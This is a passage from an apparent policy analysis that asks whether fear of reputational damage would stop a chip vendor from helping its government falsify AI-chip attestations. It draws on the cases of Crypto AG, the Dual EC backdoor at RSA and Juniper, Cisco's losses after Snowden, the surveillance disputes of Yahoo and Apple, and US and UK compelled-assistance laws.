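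Crypto AG no longer existed when the documents appeared in February 2020, so nobody can know how its customers would have reacted to proof, rather than suspicion, while it was still trading. Its successors suffered the commercial damage, mostly because of what the Swiss government did. The economics ministry had suspended their general export licences in December 2019, when it learned that press reports were coming. In June 2020 the government put off deciding on individual applications until a criminal investigation had finished. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found no legal justification for the suspension. The CIA had sold the company by then, and Linde told Miller that buying the brand was probably one of the most stupid decisions of his career.

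### How far the case carries over to chips

A large chip vendor differs from Crypto AG in ways that favour the reputation argument. The first is that it has far more money at stake. The CIA paid $17 million for the German half of Crypto AG, which values the whole company at $34 million. That is roughly the most that a scandal in 1993 could have cost its owners commercially. The chip vendor in the invented example had $48 billion of sales at risk, about 1,400 times as much.

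Crypto AG was also small and private, which let two intelligence services hide their ownership behind a Liechtenstein law firm. They could not secretly buy a listed company worth trillions of dollars, and its shareholders and directors would want it to refuse to help. The CIA never had to overcome that kind of resistance at Crypto AG after 1970, so the case is weak evidence about whether a reluctant company could keep refusing.

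Outsiders can also study chips far more easily than cipher machines. The Swiss army's experts needed about three years to obtain one suspect cipher machine, whereas researchers can rent an AI chip and publish what they find, as Gu and colleagues did with Nvidia's H100. This access should make a weakness in the design riskier for the vendor. It protects much less against a false attestation for a single machine, since every other chip of that model would pass inspection. Similarly, testing one of Crypto AG's strong machines revealed nothing about the weak ones in other countries.

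In another respect, the comparison supports scepticism that reputation would deter a chip vendor. Crypto AG compromised the security its customers were paying for, and some of them still stayed. If a chip vendor helped Washington deceive Beijing, most of its customers would have less reason to leave than Argentina had in 1982, because they would not be the ones deceived.

Greater scrutiny also doesn't guarantee public exposure, because whoever discovers the truth may prefer to keep quiet. By the late 1960s, several European intelligence services had heard or worked out that Hagelin was cooperating with the Americans. France and West Germany responded by trying to buy the company. Swedish intelligence knew from the beginning and later supplied Widman. The Swiss service used what it learned to read other countries' messages. A government that found a backdoor in an American chip could have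 the same reasons for saying nothing, so public exposure may be much less likely than discovery.

The concealment lasted 50 years, from the purchase in 1970 to the publication of proof in 2020. This is consistent with the pessimistic assumption that complicity has a 90% chance of staying hidden each decade, which implies that about 59% of such schemes would stay hidden for 50 years. But a single case is consistent with many other rates too, and the known cases exclude every operation that is still secret.

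The CIA's willingness to cover Crypto AG's losses is harder to apply to a large chip vendor. The agency could keep a small private company alive out of a secret budget, but it could hardly give a listed company $48 billion without anyone noticing. A government could make up for lost sales less conspicuously by placing large orders of its own, awarding research contracts or relaxing a regulation, without calling any of this compensation. It would need to do so only if the secret came out.

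The Soviet Union and China, the states whose position most resembles that of the rival in an AI agreement, never bought Crypto AG's machines. They suspected the company's ties to the West and, according to The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US Overseas Espionage* (2020), relied on their own cipher technology. The Swiss brand reassured countries that had no particular quarrel with the West, but not the two that had most to fear. The Americans still learned a good deal about both from messages in which other countries discussed their dealings with Moscow and Beijing.

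The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation similarly concluded that the Swiss state has practically no influence over whether a foreign supplier is trustworthy, and that the state should buy encryption only from companies that develop and make their products at home. China could follow that advice for its own communications, as it did during the Cold War, but not for a chip in an American data centre.

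## RSA Security and Cisco: what exposure cost them after 2013

Crypto AG was small and belonged to intelligence services, so its history is weak evidence of what exposure would cost a large company with ordinary shareholders. Better evidence comes from the period after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the NSA. Many of them concerned American technology companies with customers worldwide.

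RSA Security, which sold encryption software, reportedly accepted money from the NSA to promote a weak component. Cisco, the leading maker of network equipment, apparently did nothing of the kind, but the NSA tampered with its products on their way to customers. Judging by the public figures, RSA lost less business than Cisco after 2013, the opposite of what we would expect if customers punished complicity.

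### A flaw that outsiders could suspect but not prove

Encryption depends on secret keys. Computers make these keys with a random number generator, a program that expands a small secret number into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages, however strong the encryption is otherwise.

The NSA designed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security standards for American federal computers, approved it in 2006 as one of four options. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues explain how it works in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018). The generator uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the two points.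 At each step, the generator multiplies both P and Q by its current secret number, s. It outputs most of one coordinate of sQ and keeps a coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

The danger is that whoever chose the points may know a number d such that P = dQ. In that case,

**d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP**

Someone who knows d can turn an output into the generator's next secret number and predict all later outputs. The generator omits two bytes of the coordinate, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. As far as anyone publicly knows, Dual EC is secure against an attacker who doesn't know d.

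Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this attack at a conference in August 2007. They showed that the designer might have kept d but could not show that the NSA had, and NIST left Dual EC in its standard.

In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had built a weakness into a 2006 standard that two Microsoft cryptographers had criticised. NIST promptly advised against using Dual EC and withdrew it in 2014. Researchers still differ in how confidently they describe the evidence. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) treats the documents as confirmation of a deliberate backdoor, while Checkoway and colleagues write that the newspaper report strongly implied one. According to *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020), the NSA's director of research wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure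 to drop its support for Dual EC after 2007 was "regrettable", which does not amount to admitting a backdoor.

Outsiders took about a year to find the possible weakness in the published standard. Evidence of intent took another six years to appear, and it came from a leak because more mathematical analysis would not have produced it.

### RSA's ten million dollars

RSA had made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their own products. A developer who never changed the setting got the NSA's generator. RSA told its customers to stop using it in September 2013, after the newspaper report.

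Three months later, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default. He relied on two unnamed sources familiar with the contract. Tom's Guide's *NSA Paid RSA $10 Million to Use Flawed Security Standard* puts the BSAFE division's annual revenue at $27.5 million, so the payment equaled about 36% of that.

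RSA "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to include a generator it knew to be flawed. In its statement, partly reprinted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, RSA said it chose the generator, Dual EC, in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in the industry's work on stronger encryption. RSA did not say whether the NSA had paid. Most of the dozen current and former employees Menn interviewed thought the company had been wrong to sign. Several also said that government officials had misled RSA by presenting Dual EC as an advance in security.

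If RSA did not know at the start that it was helping its government cheat, fear of exposure could not have deterred it. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse after August 2007, when anyone in the field could have read about the possible backdoor. Yet RSA stopped shipping Dual EC as the default only after NIST acted in September 2013, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

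Although the $10 million fee looks small for a company with so much to lose, RSA might have accepted it even if it knew what it was doing and cared only about profit, provided it expected most customers to stay. If RSA had put the chance of exposure at 5%, the fee would have offset the risk of losing $200 million if the deal came out. That loss would have been nearly a tenth of the roughly $2.1 billion that EMC, a data storage company, paid for RSA in 2006.

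Most of RSA's customers apparently stayed after the Dual EC revelations, as there is no public sign of a large loss. Several speakers did withdraw from its annual conference in early 2014. The results of its parent, EMC, are little help in measuring any damage, because RSA brought in only a small part of EMC's revenue. Dell later acquired EMC, and in 2020 it sold RSA to a group led by the investment firm Symphony Technology Group for about $2.1 billion, almost exactly what EMC had paid 14 years earlier. That was a poor return for a technology company in those years. However, RSA's business had changed a good deal by then, so the price is not enough to determine how much of the poor return, if any, was due to Dual EC.

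The weak component may also have affected too few buyers to make many of them leave. Menn says in *Insight into the NSA's Weakening of Crypto Standards* that RSA was the only major company to adopt Dual EC as a default, and *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) describes the use of Dual EC in practice as apparently rare.

### Juniper and the same component

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in October 2008, more than a year after the public warning. When the Snowden documents revived the issue, Juniper assured customers that they were safe because it had generated its own Q instead of using the official one, and because it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator before using it.

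Checkoway and colleagues took the firewall's software apart and found that the second generator never ran. A counter reached its final value too early, so the firewall sent raw Dual EC output. The 2008 release had also lengthened a random value that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of a connection from 20 bytes to 32, and an attacker needs about 26 bytes. The researchers bought a firewall, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted their own test connections.

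Juniper's own engineers appear to have made all these changes. The software alone could not show whether they had made a mistake, or whether anyone knew the number d corresponding to Juniper's point Q. Juniper has never explained how it generated Q.

In 2012 an intruder broke into Juniper's systems and replaced the point Q in its software with another. Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years before announcing in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Testing the output could not have revealed the change, because the output looks equally random with either point to anyone who doesn't know d.

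Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that the Pentagon told Juniper it would need to include Dual EC to qualify for certain future contracts. Its sources are a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees, all unnamed. Some engineers were worried, but the company agreed in order to keep a large customer. By this account, the cost of refusing, R in the vendor's calculation, was ordinary lost business, so the government did not need a secret order.

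Two people involved in Juniper's investigation also told Bloomberg that the intruders belonged to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* notes that the US government has never published a finding on who was responsible. If Bloomberg's sources are right, China may have used a weakness that suited Washington against Juniper's customers, which included American military agencies. That risk might make a home government hesitate to ask for a weakness in a chip's design. It would have less reason to hesitate over a single false attestation, which leaves no weakness for the rival to use.

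More than ten years after Juniper added Dual EC, accounts of who was responsible still rely on unnamed sources. A customer who wanted to punish Juniper for complicity would have had to decide without knowing whether the company had been complicit.

### Cisco's missing orders

Cisco's losses appeared much sooner. Chief executive John Chambers told analysts in November 2013 that orders from the company's five largest emerging markets were 21% lower than a year earlier (*Q1 2014 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2013). They had fallen 30% in Russia, 25% in Brazil, and 18% each in China, India and Mexico. Across all emerging markets, order growth fell from 13% to minus 12% in two quarters. These markets made up just over a fifth of Cisco's product business, and Chambers estimated the effect on the company's overall growth at four to five percentage points.

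The timing fits the disclosures, since the earlier quarter ended before they began in June 2013 and the later one ran from August to October. Customers in some of these countries also had new reasons to be angry. In September, for example, the Guardian reported that the NSA had spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company.

Cisco's executives blamed the NSA for only part of the fall. Asked about surveillance, Chambers said he did not think it was "the major factor across all of emerging markets" but did think it was a factor in China, TahawulTech reports. The finance chief, Frank Calderoni, also saw the strongest political backlash in China but found it hard to separate politics from the economy, according to BIIA's *Cisco results buffeted by macroeconomic conditions*. Both men had reason to choose their words carefully, because blaming the NSA would have excused a bad quarter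 but also reminded customers why they might want to leave.

Cisco's weak sales had other possible causes. Wolf Street's *NSA Spying Crushes US Tech Companies in Emerging Markets* notes that Cisco's Chinese business had already been flat a year earlier. IBM had just reported a 9% fall in emerging-market revenue, which Fortune's *Cisco may now be better at seeing the future* (2013) attributes largely to a change in Chinese economic policy. Fortune also mentions speculation that Beijing was retaliating for American restrictions on Huawei, Cisco's Chinese competitor. Cisco was also replacing some of its main products and deliberately giving up low-profit sales of set-top boxes.

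The country figures also make it harder to attribute the whole decline to spying. Orders from China, India and Mexico all fell by 18%, though Chambers singled out China as the place where surveillance mattered. Either customers in India and Mexico were just as offended, or something else was reducing orders in all three countries.

The weakness lasted for at least a year. eWeek's *Cisco Continues to Struggle in Emerging Markets* reports that in the next quarter orders fell only 3% in emerging markets overall, but 12% in Brazil, Russia, India and China combined. In the quarter after that, Cisco reported falls of 27% in Brazil and 28% in Russia. By August 2014 the decline had slowed to 13% in Brazil but deepened to 23% in China, according to Business Insider's *Everything Cisco Is Saying About Emerging Markets Is Depressing*. Each figure is a change from the same quarter a year earlier, so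 the later declines are measured against orders that were already weak or that came just before the slump.

Growth elsewhere made up for much of this. In November 2014, Cisco's total quarterly sales were 1% higher than a year before (Huddleston, 2014, *Cisco's CFO is out as sales nudge forward but profits dip*).

### Blamed for what the NSA did

The orders had begun to fall before the public saw strong evidence about Cisco's products. On 30 December 2013 Der Spiegel described an NSA catalogue of tools for breaking into equipment from Cisco, HP, Huawei, Samsung and others. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* included an NSA document describing how the agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed its own implants and sent the packages on. An accompanying photograph showed staff opening a Cisco box.

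Chambers wrote to President Obama that month to protest, and asked for rules to restrain the agency. Cisco denied helping any government weaken its products, and nothing in the document suggests the company knew about the interceptions.

The NSA did not need Cisco's consent, so some routers would have reached customers with implants no matter how much Cisco valued its reputation. A buyer in Brazil could not tell from the router whether Cisco had helped. Either way, the practical remedy was to buy from a company outside the NSA's reach.

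China's central government went furthest. According to a Reuters analysis in Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015), Cisco had 60 products on the approved purchasing list for central ministries in 2012 and none by late 2014. The government also dropped Apple, the security firm McAfee and the software company Citrix from the list. The number of approved foreign brands fell by a third, and fewer than half of those with security-related products remained. Over the same two years, the list grew by more than 2,000 products, almost all of them Chinese.

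Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Reuters that Snowden's disclosures had caused real concern among China's top leaders. An unnamed executive at a Western technology firm called the security worries a pretext for building up domestic industry. HP's treatment is some evidence for the executive's view. The company appeared in the same NSA catalogue as Cisco, yet Data Center Knowledge's *China Removes Cisco, Others from List of Approved Government Service Providers* reports that HP and Dell still had approved products. If Beijing had only been removing brands that the NSA could break into, HP should have gone too. But Beijing could have had both motives, and if it already wanted to buy Chinese routers, Snowden's disclosures would have made that much easier.

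The list covered only regular purchases by central ministries. Local governments, state-owned companies and the army bought separately, and Cisco insisted it could still sell to all of them.

### Forecasts, cloud sales and share prices

Some analysts expected far greater damage. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud computing companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in foreign business over three years. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the loss to the wider industry could reach $180 billion. In June 2015 ITIF gave no new total, but it expected the impact to exceed its first estimate, according to *Snowden revelations costly for US tech firms, study says* (Lever, 2015). Daniel Castro, an ITIF researcher, told Fortune (2015) that he could not put a limit on the losses because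 there was "no end in sight".

The cloud companies' sales still rose rapidly. According to Amazon's annual accounts, revenue at its cloud division, the largest in the industry, grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. The division's sales from 2014 to 2016 totaled about $25 billion, within the range that ITIF had expected the whole American cloud industry to lose abroad in three years.

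Rapid growth does not rule out a loss, since sales might have grown faster without Snowden's disclosures. Claire Cain Miller, in *Revelations of NSA Spying Cost US Tech Companies*, also pointed out that multiyear contracts were hiding the early effects. But many of those contracts would have come up for renewal by 2016, and if foreign customers had been leaving in large numbers, growth would probably have slowed.

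Investors were not much alarmed either. *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches* (Sinanaj, Cziesla et al., 2015) examined 27 cases in which newspapers linked a listed company to NSA surveillance between June 2013 and March 2014. The companies included RSA's parent and Cisco. Over the two days ending on the day of the news, their shares fell by an average of 0.52%, after allowing for movements in the wider market. A day later the loss had shrunk to 0.40% and was no longer statistically significant.

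Even this modest result is uncertain, because the 27 cases fall on only 12 dates, and six companies share 30 December 2013. The sample therefore contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. It also mixes companies that had handed over data with victims of hacking such as Petrobras. RSA is the only case of weakened encryption, and the date used for it is in September 2013, three months before Menn reported the payment.

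### What a chip vendor could expect to lose

We can use these cases to estimate L, the sales at risk, roughly for the hypothetical vendor, which has a market value of $3 trillion and earns $80 billion a year in foreign profit. If its share price fell 0.52%, its shareholders would lose about $16 billion. If refusing its government would cost $10 billion, the vendor would refuse only when the chance of exposure was above about 64%.

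Cisco's orders suggest a similar figure. If the NSA caused the whole slump in emerging markets, which Cisco's executives denied, and the slump cost the company 5% of its sales, operating profit would drop by about 11% at the margins Cisco reported that quarter. Profit would fall faster than sales because a company cannot cut its staff and research as quickly as it loses orders. The same drop in the chip vendor's foreign profit would cost it around $9 billion in one year. That is less than it would lose by refusing, even if exposure were certain. If the slump lasted three years, the vendor would lose about $26 billion, and it would refuse if the chance of exposure were above 39%.

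Both estimates could be too low. Snowden's documents embarrassed much of the American technology industry at once, so a customer who wanted to leave one American supplier could not easily find another that was free of suspicion. A scandal about a single chip vendor would give its competitors a chance to take its customers. But a false attestation would not threaten the customers themselves, as the surveillance revealed in 2013 did.

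The losses also varied widely between customers. Cisco's orders from American businesses rose in the same quarter that its orders from Russia fell by 30%. The longest-lasting loss was the business of Chinese ministries, whose government saw itself as a target and wanted to favour domestic suppliers. An AI chip vendor that has already lost much of its Chinese market to export controls has less of this business to lose.

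Cisco's experience also suggests that innocence gives a vendor little protection, because customers in 2013 seem to have judged the company mainly by its nationality. RSA, which the NSA had reportedly paid, kept most of its business, while Cisco, whose parcels the agency had opened, lost orders across several continents. A vendor that expects the same treatment has reason to lobby against its government's schemes, as Chambers did, but refusing to join them would protect few of its sales.

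## Yahoo and Apple: what happens when a company refuses its own government

A vendor that wants to protect its reputation may have no legal right to refuse its government. Yahoo challenged an American surveillance law in secret in 2008 and lost. Apple has had more success. It publicly refused an FBI demand in 2016, and it has been fighting a secret British order since 2025. These disputes are the best evidence for the reputation argument because they show large companies resisting governments at some risk to themselves.

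### Yahoo's secret defeat

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the US government order communications companies to help it spy on people it believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. Yahoo refused to comply with the orders it received, so the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to enforce them. Yahoo argued that the orders violated its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. According to a US Department of Justice summary, the court ruled against Yahoo on 25 April 2008, and an appeals court upheld the ruling on 22 August.

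The court refused to suspend its order while Yahoo appealed, so the company began complying under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. *U.S. threatened Yahoo with daily fine if it did not comply* (Yost, 2014) describes a brief in which the attorney general argued that the court should never have let Yahoo challenge the directives.

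The government also threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week, according to ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*. After 12 weeks the total would have reached about $7.2 billion, roughly Yahoo's revenue for 2008. Without the doubling, a year of defiance would have cost $91 million, which a company of Yahoo's size could have paid.

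A fine that keeps doubling soon exceeds any loss of sales. The hypothetical chip vendor's total fine would pass $10 billion, the assumed cost of refusing, in the 13th week and the $48 billion of sales at risk in the 15th. From then on, the vendor would lose less by complying, even if it were certain to be exposed.

Yahoo's customers could not reward it for resisting because they did not know it had resisted. The court published the appeal ruling in January 2009 with the company's name hidden, as Silicon Republic notes. In June 2013 Snowden's documents named Yahoo as one of the companies whose users' messages the NSA collected through its PRISM programme. The government did not release the legal briefs until 11 September 2014, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Oral Argument Transcript from the Protect America Act Litigation*. By then about seven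 years had passed since Yahoo's refusal, and the public had known for more than a year that the company had helped.

Yahoo's general counsel said in 2014 that the company had considered the surveillance unconstitutional. Its managers may also have worried about how users would react if they learned of it. Either way, they wanted to refuse but could not. A Chinese official who had correctly judged their motives in 2008 might have wrongly concluded that Yahoo's email was safe to use.

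The defeat also weakened other companies' resistance. With the court's permission, the government showed them documents from the case to persuade them to cooperate, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The defeat may also have made Yahoo less willing to resist. Menn reported for Reuters in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to scan its users' incoming email for American intelligence agencies, partly because executives thought they would lose if they fought. Yahoo called the report misleading.

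### How Congress protected the telephone companies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several American telephone companies chose to help the NSA intercept messages without court orders, relying on the administration's written assurances that the programme was lawful. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, and customers filed about 40 lawsuits.

In July 2008, while Yahoo was waiting for a ruling on its appeal, Congress passed a law that required judges to dismiss such a lawsuit if the attorney general certified that the company had received those written assurances. A federal judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and in 2012 the Supreme Court declined to revive them.

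The loss a vendor fears from exposure, L, can include damages as well as lost sales. Congress could cancel a telephone company's damages even after the secret had come out, although it could not make customers stay. A chip vendor might now expect similar protection if it were caught helping Washington. That protection would not apply in German or Indian courts, where some of its customers could also sue.

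### Apple's refusal in 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had an iPhone that one of them had used, but feared the phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit and let the FBI try passcodes quickly. The phone would accept only software signed with Apple's secret key, so the FBI could not write its own.

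Apple's case resembles the chip vendor's because the government wanted the company's signature on something the company would never have approved. But the signature would have been truthful, because Apple would have written the software.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter refusing to comply with the order, and the company asked the court to cancel it. The Justice Department complained that Apple seemed to be protecting its "public brand marketing strategy", which is the motive the reputation argument predicts. Apple had told customers that it could not read their phones, and it fought its home government in a terrorism case rather than weaken that promise.

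No higher court decided who was right. In late February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to issue a similar order in a drug case. In March the FBI dropped the California case because an outside party had found a way into the phone, so Apple never had to choose between complying and paying a fine like the one Yahoo faced.

Apple could make its case to customers only because they knew about the order. The government chose to file its request publicly, although Apple had reportedly asked it to file under seal. The government may have expected public support because the case involved a terrorist attack. Other large technology companies then backed Apple in court. A government that wanted to deceive China could not file publicly without revealing the deception.

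Apple's customers also had a direct interest in the outcome, because the same software could have threatened their own phones. A false report about one machine would directly affect few of a chip vendor's customers.

### Britain's secret order

Apple's second dispute began in January 2025, when Britain's Home Office gave it a technical capability notice, an order to remain able to give the authorities access to users' data when they have a warrant. Companies that receive one are generally barred from confirming that it exists, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*.

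The order concerned backups on iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Some users had turned on Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts backups so that not even Apple can read them. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* quotes a tribunal document that describes the order's obligations as applying "globally" to all iCloud users. The tribunal had agreed to treat these facts as assumptions to avoid breaching the secrecy rules.

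Someone leaked the order to the Washington Post. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users, and in March it challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The US director of national intelligence objected publicly, and President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about with China. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that by October the Home Office had issued a new order covering only British users, and that the tribunal dismissed Apple's challenge because circumstances had changed.

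Apple has since challenged the narrower order too, according to Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the Home Office could no longer refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* reports that the tribunal also issued sealed rulings. The government does not have to withdraw the order, and British users still cannot turn on the feature. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that a final hearing is expected in 2027.

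The secrecy restrained Apple, which could not discuss the order, more than the government. The tribunal inferred that ministers or senior officials had authorised briefings to two newspapers confirming the order, according to the judgment as quoted in Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide* (2026).

Apple's resistance to Britain is weaker evidence of how a vendor would respond to pressure from Washington, because Britain is not Apple's home country. Apple could withdraw a feature from Britain and keep selling phones there. It also had the support of the US government, which has far more influence in London than any company does. An American chip vendor resisting an American order would have no such ally, and it could hardly leave the United States. The American pressure on Britain also followed a leak, without which the worldwide order might still be in force.

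Apple's withdrawal of the feature is nevertheless encouraging, because it warned users without revealing the order. A chip vendor might similarly stop offering attestation if its government demanded a false report. China would then know it could no longer rely on the signed reports, even if nobody told it why. But attestation is also useful to banks and hospitals, so a vendor might be unwilling to withdraw it everywhere over a demand about one machine. Its government could also forbid the withdrawal to keep the demand secret.

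Withdrawing a feature also does not fully defeat a government's demand. Apple kept its promise not to build a backdoor, but British users lost Advanced Data Protection. Without it, Apple holds the keys to most British backups and needs no backdoor to hand over their contents when it receives a valid legal request.

### Which American laws could reach a chip designer

Most compelled-assistance laws deal with access to information, so they are better suited to reading China's test questions than to obtaining a false report.

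Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act succeeded the law that Yahoo fought. It covers communications providers, including telephone, email and cloud companies. In 2024 Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Directives under Section 702 require companies to keep the surveillance secret, and the act bars lawsuits against companies for complying.

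Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but a court order from March authorised the surveillance for another year, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says companies must therefore still comply or risk fines of $250,000 a day, as KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports. Yahoo's case supports her view, because the Protect America Act expired in February 2008, two months before the court ordered Yahoo to comply with directives issued under it.

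Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported in April that certain telephone carriers might stop taking part if the law lapsed. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) also describes carriers' warnings that they could not be expected to bear the legal liability. The carriers feared being sued and said much less about losing customers. Their cooperation may therefore depend more on legal immunity than on concern for their reputation.

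The existing court orders run until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but wanted Congress to renew the law soon so that companies would not start refusing. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

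A company that only designs and sells chips is probably not a communications provider, although no public ruling has applied the 2024 wording to one. Nvidia also runs online services, including those that China's software would use to check a chip's certificates, so part of its business might qualify. Even then, Section 702 is a power to collect foreigners' communications. Washington might use it to get the Chinese test questions from a cloud company, but signing a false report does not collect any communications.

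An older part of the same act might suit the test questions better. It lets the court authorise surveillance of a foreign power and order any "specified person" to give technical help in secret. That person could presumably be a chip designer. This part does not expire (Homeland Security News Wire, *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026).

In Apple's case, the FBI relied on a different law, the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. The act can cover almost anyone, including a chip designer. It does not itself impose secrecy, but a judge can seal a case and forbid the company to discuss it. In 1977 the Supreme Court used the act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it and whether the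 FBI needed its help.

An order under the All Writs Act has to support something already before a court, such as a search warrant. Deceiving a foreign government about a treaty involves no court proceeding, so the act seems a poor basis for demanding a false attestation. It might be more useful to a government that has a warrant to read the contents of a protected area. It is unsettled whether the act can require a company to write and sign new software, because the two magistrate judges disagreed in 2016 and neither decision binds other courts.

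The Defense Production Act of 1950 clearly covers chip designers. It lets the president require businesses to accept government contracts for materials and services and prioritize them over other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The act has no general secrecy rule, but a contract can be classified. Wilfully disobeying an order under the act carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A large vendor could easily afford the fine, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously.

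A false signature would be an unusual service to order, and no court has decided whether the act could require one. Current regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, which might cover false reports, since no chip vendor openly sells them. The government would have a better argument for ordering modified chips or firmware, since vendors already produce both. It could then use them to produce the false report itself.

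Congress has repeatedly extended the act for short periods, and it is due to expire on 11 December 2026 under a funding law that President Trump signed in September. A few sections have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One of them protects companies from damages for anything they do to comply with an order under the act. A company would therefore have immunity before it helped, and would not need Congress to grant it afterwards, as the telephone companies did.

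### The British law

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the law behind the order to Apple, covers telecommunications operators, a term broad enough to include foreign companies that serve British users. Besides technical capability notices, the act provides for national security notices, which can require an operator to take whatever steps a minister considers necessary for national security. A judge must approve both kinds of notice, and the recipient may not disclose them without permission.

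The wording of Britain's national security notice comes closer to covering a false signature than that of any of the American powers, but the notice applies only to telecommunications operators, and a chip designer may not be one. Arm, a British company, mostly licenses processor designs to Nvidia and many other companies, and does not carry anyone's messages. A vendor that runs an online service for checking attestations might qualify as an operator. Britain is not publicly known to have sent such a notice to a chip designer, but the secrecy rules would hide it if it had.

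A Chinese official could reasonably point out that American critics emphasize China's intelligence law, which requires companies to assist the state. American and British laws compelling such help are narrower and let companies object, but much of that process can be secret.

### Can a government make a company sign a lie?

An American vendor ordered to sign a false report could invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that schools could not force children to salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his licence plate.

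Apple used this defence in 2016, arguing that software is speech and that the order would make it write and sign code it disagreed with. The government replied that the software was a tool for opening a phone and expressed no view to anyone. The case ended before a court ruled on the defence.

A chip vendor would have a stronger claim than Apple, because an attestation is a statement of fact and the government would want the company to sign one it knew was false. But a court might decide that a signature a chip produces automatically is not the company's speech, or that national security justifies the order. The hearing would almost certainly be secret, so China would not learn whether the vendor had raised the defence or won.

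The government might also avoid the question by demanding the signing key. In a March 2016 brief, the Justice Department suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key if it preferred not to write the software itself. It cited the case of Lavabit, a small email service that Snowden had used. In 2013 a judge fined Lavabit and its owner $5,000 a day for failing to provide the service's encryption keys in a usable form. An appeals court upheld the penalty the next year on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government was entitled to the keys.

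If the government had the key that Nvidia uses to certify genuine chips, it could certify a chip that does not exist and sign any report it liked. Nvidia itself would not have made a false statement, which would weaken its claim of compelled speech. Lavabit's owner handed over the keys and closed the service, but a listed company worth trillions of dollars is unlikely to shut down.

### Help that needs no order

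A government can avoid these legal uncertainties by asking for voluntary help. The telephone companies that helped the NSA after 2001 did so without court orders, and RSA and Juniper reportedly adopted Dual EC under ordinary contracts or to win them. Reputation should matter most when a vendor is free to refuse, but it apparently didn't deter these companies.

One telephone company, Qwest, reportedly declined the NSA's request because it doubted that the programme was legal. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the agency had punished Qwest by withholding a contract. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, of which a jury convicted him, so it is weak evidence. Still, a government can punish a refusal in many ways without a legal order, such as by denying a chip vendor the export licences it needs to sell abroad.

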